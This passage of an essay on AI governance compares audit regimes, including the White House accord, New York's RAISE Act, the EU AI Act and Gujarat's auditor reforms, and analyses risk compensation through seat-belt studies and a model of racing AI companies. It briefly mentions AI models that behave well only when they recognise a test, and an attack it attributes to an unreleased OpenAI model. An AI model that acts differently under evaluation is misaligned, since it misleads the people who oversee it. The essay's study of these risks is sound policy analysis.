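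The table compares the accord with Gujarat's two systems and with laws in New York and the European Union.

| Check | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | What must companies publish? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory | Nothing; reports go to the regulator | Fines or closure, if the regulator believes the report |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Nothing; reports go to the regulator | The same penalties, on better evidence |
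| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Nothing | The board committee sees that the company fixes it |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | Not applicable | A safety plan | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m, for failing to report or lying |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can appoint experts | The Commission, for those experts | A summary of training data | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |

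The EU comes closest to Gujarat's reforms. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company with $10bn in revenue could face a fine of $300m, a hundred times New York's maximum. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and largely exempts research before that. The unreleased model that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face attack might fall outside the Act.

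New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee those developers. The law relies on companies to describe their own conduct and mainly penalises them for failing to report or making false statements, so a company that honestly disclosed a weak safety plan might face no penalty.

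Other American laws address auditing more directly. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois now requires safety audits (under SB 315). A requirement ensures that audits happen, but they can still be inaccurate, as Gujarat's compulsory audits were. California has concentrated on the auditors. An early version of its bill AB 1405 would have made them enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose among several such bodies, the most lenient might attract the most clients. Crowell & Moring report that California has since enacted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. This should keep out incompetent auditors, but a competent one can still want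 to please a client. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, could see much more than a visiting auditor. In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But the host company still controls what they see. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI excluded its own response from the investigation. Long contact may also make evaluators sympathetic to their hosts. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest, though, that better incentives can at least reduce the bias.

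Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects those who report catastrophic risks at frontier developers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have to rely on weaker general laws. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Such laws reduce what an employee loses by speaking up, but she may still lose a lot if her company's shares are rising fast.

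### Safety audits and speed

Even a perfect auditor under the White House accord would check safety controls, not the company's speed. Gan argues that the accord therefore can't slow the race. In his model, a company gains as much from speed after the accord as before. Writing the same promises into law would make them binding but would still let each company set its own pace.

Audits could nonetheless lower the risk in Gan's model by getting companies to do more safety research. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk to 63% if companies kept to their original speed, but they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

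The model leaves out one way audits might slow a company. An auditor who finds a serious flaw could persuade the board to delay a launch or halt a training run, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes stop for safety reasons. Auditors could also give rivals the early warning that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need in order to keep to a slower pace. They could, for example, measure how much computing power each company puts into capability research, though the accord doesn't require this.

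The signatories have promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Stigler's theory suggests another danger, that six powerful companies will write standards their smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

### Falling behind a rival country

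Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would hand the lead to a rival country, usually China. At a 2025 summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that too many rules could destroy the AI industry in its early days. That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that America would otherwise lose the race. The argument has some force against rules that bind only one side. If the leading country slowed and its rival did not, the world might end up with the same dangerous systems a little later, under a government that cared less about safety.

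In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the case for giving up regulation for the sake of national security depends on three false claims: that the extra speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that racing without safeguards makes the country safer.

On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gives up safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. But a narrow lead is easier to lose, and a few months might matter a great deal if the first country to automate AI research could then build a permanent lead. We can infer little about whether that would happen from past gaps between systems that couldn't automate AI research. The objection from national competition is therefore strongest for people who expect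 very rapid progress, although they also tend to have the most reason to fear an uncontrolled race.

Abiri's claim that good regulation often helps innovation is harder to accept as a general rule. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites finds that its effects on competitiveness are generally small. American drug regulation after 1962 is a less encouraging example. Rules also differ greatly in how much they delay companies. An audit that runs alongside development might delay a company by days, while a limit on computing power for research could delay it by years. Someone who opposes the limit because of competition with China can support the audit without contradicting themselves.

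Abiri's third reply is the most persuasive, because some safety rules protect a country's lead. A company with weak security may lose its best model to foreign spies, and its work would then benefit the rival country. Screening synthetic DNA orders makes a biological attack harder, whichever country's AI the attacker uses. Abiri also warns that governments racing towards AI more capable than people could end up deploying systems they can't control. Neither country would gain from winning that race, but each could still fear that the other would keep racing if it stopped. A national audit law can't remove that fear, though credible inspections in both countries might reduce it.

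## Whether safeguards lead people to take more risk

The companies in Gan's model respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels part of its benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. People who argue about technology often call it moral hazard too, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the two have different causes. Moral hazard arises when someone else bears the loss, while risk compensation arises when an action becomes less likely to cause any loss. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely because he can stop sooner, even if he would have to pay for a crash himself.

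The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that riskier behaviour takes away. Suppose new brakes would prevent 100 deaths a year if everyone drove as before. If they prevent only 70, the offset is partial, at 30%. If they prevent none, the offset is full, at 100%. An offset above 100% means that deaths rise, and a negative offset means that the brakes make drivers more careful.

### Seat belts

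American rules of 1966 required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Sam Peltzman disagreed in a 1975 paper. His most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). His data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and drivers had had more non-fatal accidents. He reasoned that drivers weigh safety against time, so they hurry more when a crash is less likely to kill them.

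People who wear seat belts would have to change their behaviour a lot to offset all of the protection. Laboratory studies suggest that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash, so a belt wearer would have to crash 67% to 100% more often to lose that benefit. But pedestrians get no protection from a driver's belt, so any extra crashes leave them worse off.

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations for deaths over time were unstable and inconsistent with his comparisons between places. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or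 no offset. Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he defends the theory, says the remaining dispute is about the size of the effect, and denies ever opposing wearing belts.

Laws that require people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every other state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data from all the states and Washington, DC, for 1983 to 1997. It counts deaths among people in cars separately from deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A driver's belt can affect the second group only by changing how the person drives, so if belts make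 drivers careless, deaths in that group should rise with belt use.

People may be more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison between states would be misleading. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 where they needed another reason for the stop.

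Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The data can't rule out a small effect, but even at the upper end of the margin of error, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would kill about 300 more pedestrians and cyclists a year while saving at least 1,500 people in cars. In one version of the analysis, the stricter laws were associated with about 9% more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. This association disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav could not explain it.

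The same study shows how easily a researcher could mistake a bad forecast for risk compensation. The government expected the rise in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the gap to the government's method, which overstated the benefit by estimating belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of from roadside counts. A researcher who attributed the whole gap to careless driving would calculate that it had offset about 46% to 73% of the expected benefit.

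Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had adopted stricter enforcement. They found that the stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, and their main models again showed no effect on pedestrians and cyclists. When they gave more weight to populous states, however, three of four estimates showed an association between stricter enforcement and more deaths outside cars. Such deaths may therefore have offset part of the reduction, but they are very unlikely to have offset all of it, because far more people die in cars than as pedestrians or cyclists. These studies don't directly retest Peltzman's claim, because he studied rules about the safety equipment manufacturers had to install, rather than laws requiring people to wear seatbelts.

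Racing drivers may respond more strongly to safer cars than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safer cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged, because drivers fully offset the improvement by taking more risk. Formula One drivers are a small and unusual group, so the estimate may not apply to anyone else. But we would expect a larger offset than with seat belts if the offset depends on the reward for speed, since driving faster may win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. AI companies in a race are more like the racing driver in this respect.

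### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions.

Two experiments found no such effect. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some of their more than 650 participants about aerosol injection, then let everyone pay to reduce emissions. Those who were told paid for larger reductions, apparently because the idea alarmed them. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and plans to cut emissions among 2,284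 Americans. Learning about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these, and further tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter much.

These results are good evidence about how the public reacts to a short description of an untried technology. They are weaker evidence about governments and oil companies, whose decisions affect emissions far more. A minister who wants to postpone an unpopular carbon tax might use geoengineering as an excuse even if it didn't change voters' opinions. People might also respond differently to a system that was already cooling the planet.

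### Safety research in a race

When the three racing companies in Gan's model have to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but his equations imply that it would have fallen to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%. The extra capability research therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

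If safety research becomes more productive while its share stays at 5%, the offset is between 26% and 34%.

| Change at all three companies | Capability research after the change | Risk if capability research stayed at 50% | Risk once companies speed up | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share raised to 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share raised to 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
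| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| Safety research 50% more productive | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% (the maximum) | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The companies speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for a delay to remove. A racing company still accepts another month's delay only if that cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3%. At the old speed, a month's delay now cuts it by less than that, but the prize for winning is as large as before, so each company goes faster. Its safety researchers then have less time to learn before each new level of capability, which makes delay more valuable again. The companies stop accelerating when a month's delay again cuts the hazard by 8.3%, or when they run out of computing power.

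More productive safety research can be a reason to go faster even without rivalry. Under a common rule, a 25% gain in its productivity would raise the best share for capability research from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%. Even a group that counted the whole danger to its members would therefore use some of the extra safety to finish sooner.

The size of the offset depends on doubtful assumptions. The companies in Gan's model know exactly how dangerous their work is and how much safer it has become. They also ignore revenue from customers during the race. At a safety share of 25%, they would have no computing power left to serve customers, which real companies could hardly sustain. If they had to reserve some, they would have less room to speed up, and the offset might be smaller. Gan also keeps the prize fixed, but safer models might sell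 better, which would make the prize larger and the race faster. His figures are best read as an illustration that competition can offset a substantial part of the benefit without cancelling all of it.

### When the offset exceeds 100%

A safeguard can increase the total risk if fear of an accident was all that held people back. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states race to use a new technology. Each can use a powerful version, choose a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. Suppose the powerful version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so both states settle for a weaker one with a 2% chance. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 8%, and the states decide it is now worth using, which raises the risk they face from 2% to 8%. If the researchers had cut the powerful version's risk to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

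Stafford and colleagues find that beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that level sooner because they need a smaller improvement before they will use the powerful version. Nielsen similarly fears that alignment research will bring forward a superintelligence that companies might otherwise hesitate to build. This argument is stronger when fear is keeping everyone from deploying a system than when companies are already racing to sell it.

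False confidence can also raise the offset above 100%. Suppose a new safety test would lower the risk from 10% to 8% if a company changed nothing else. The company's managers believe the risk has fallen to 4%, so they skip other precautions that would have prevented 3 percentage points of risk. The actual risk is now 11%, and the offset is 150%. This could happen with AI models that behave well only when they recognise a test. A better safeguard would not correct the mistake unless the managers also learned how well it worked.

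If riskier behaviour offsets part of a safeguard's benefit, that is a reason to expect less from the safeguard and perhaps to pay less for it. If a precaution would prevent $100m of harm with behaviour unchanged, and riskier behaviour offsets 30% of that, the precaution is worth up to $70m. Refusing to buy it for $20m because of the offset would forgo a net benefit of $50m.

Withholding safeguards might not slow a race. If safety research in Gan's model were a quarter less productive than in his baseline, the companies would raise capability research from 50% to 95%, because they would learn too little from a month's delay to make waiting worthwhile. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 89%.

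A safeguard can save lives overall and still harm outsiders. If it saves 1,000 drivers but encourages faster driving that kills 300 more pedestrians, the offset is only 30%, but pedestrians are worse off. The remedy is to limit the risky behaviour too, as governments do when they set speed limits as well as requiring seat belts. The equivalent in Gan's model is a common rule on the speed of capability research, which would stop companies from using better safety research to race faster.
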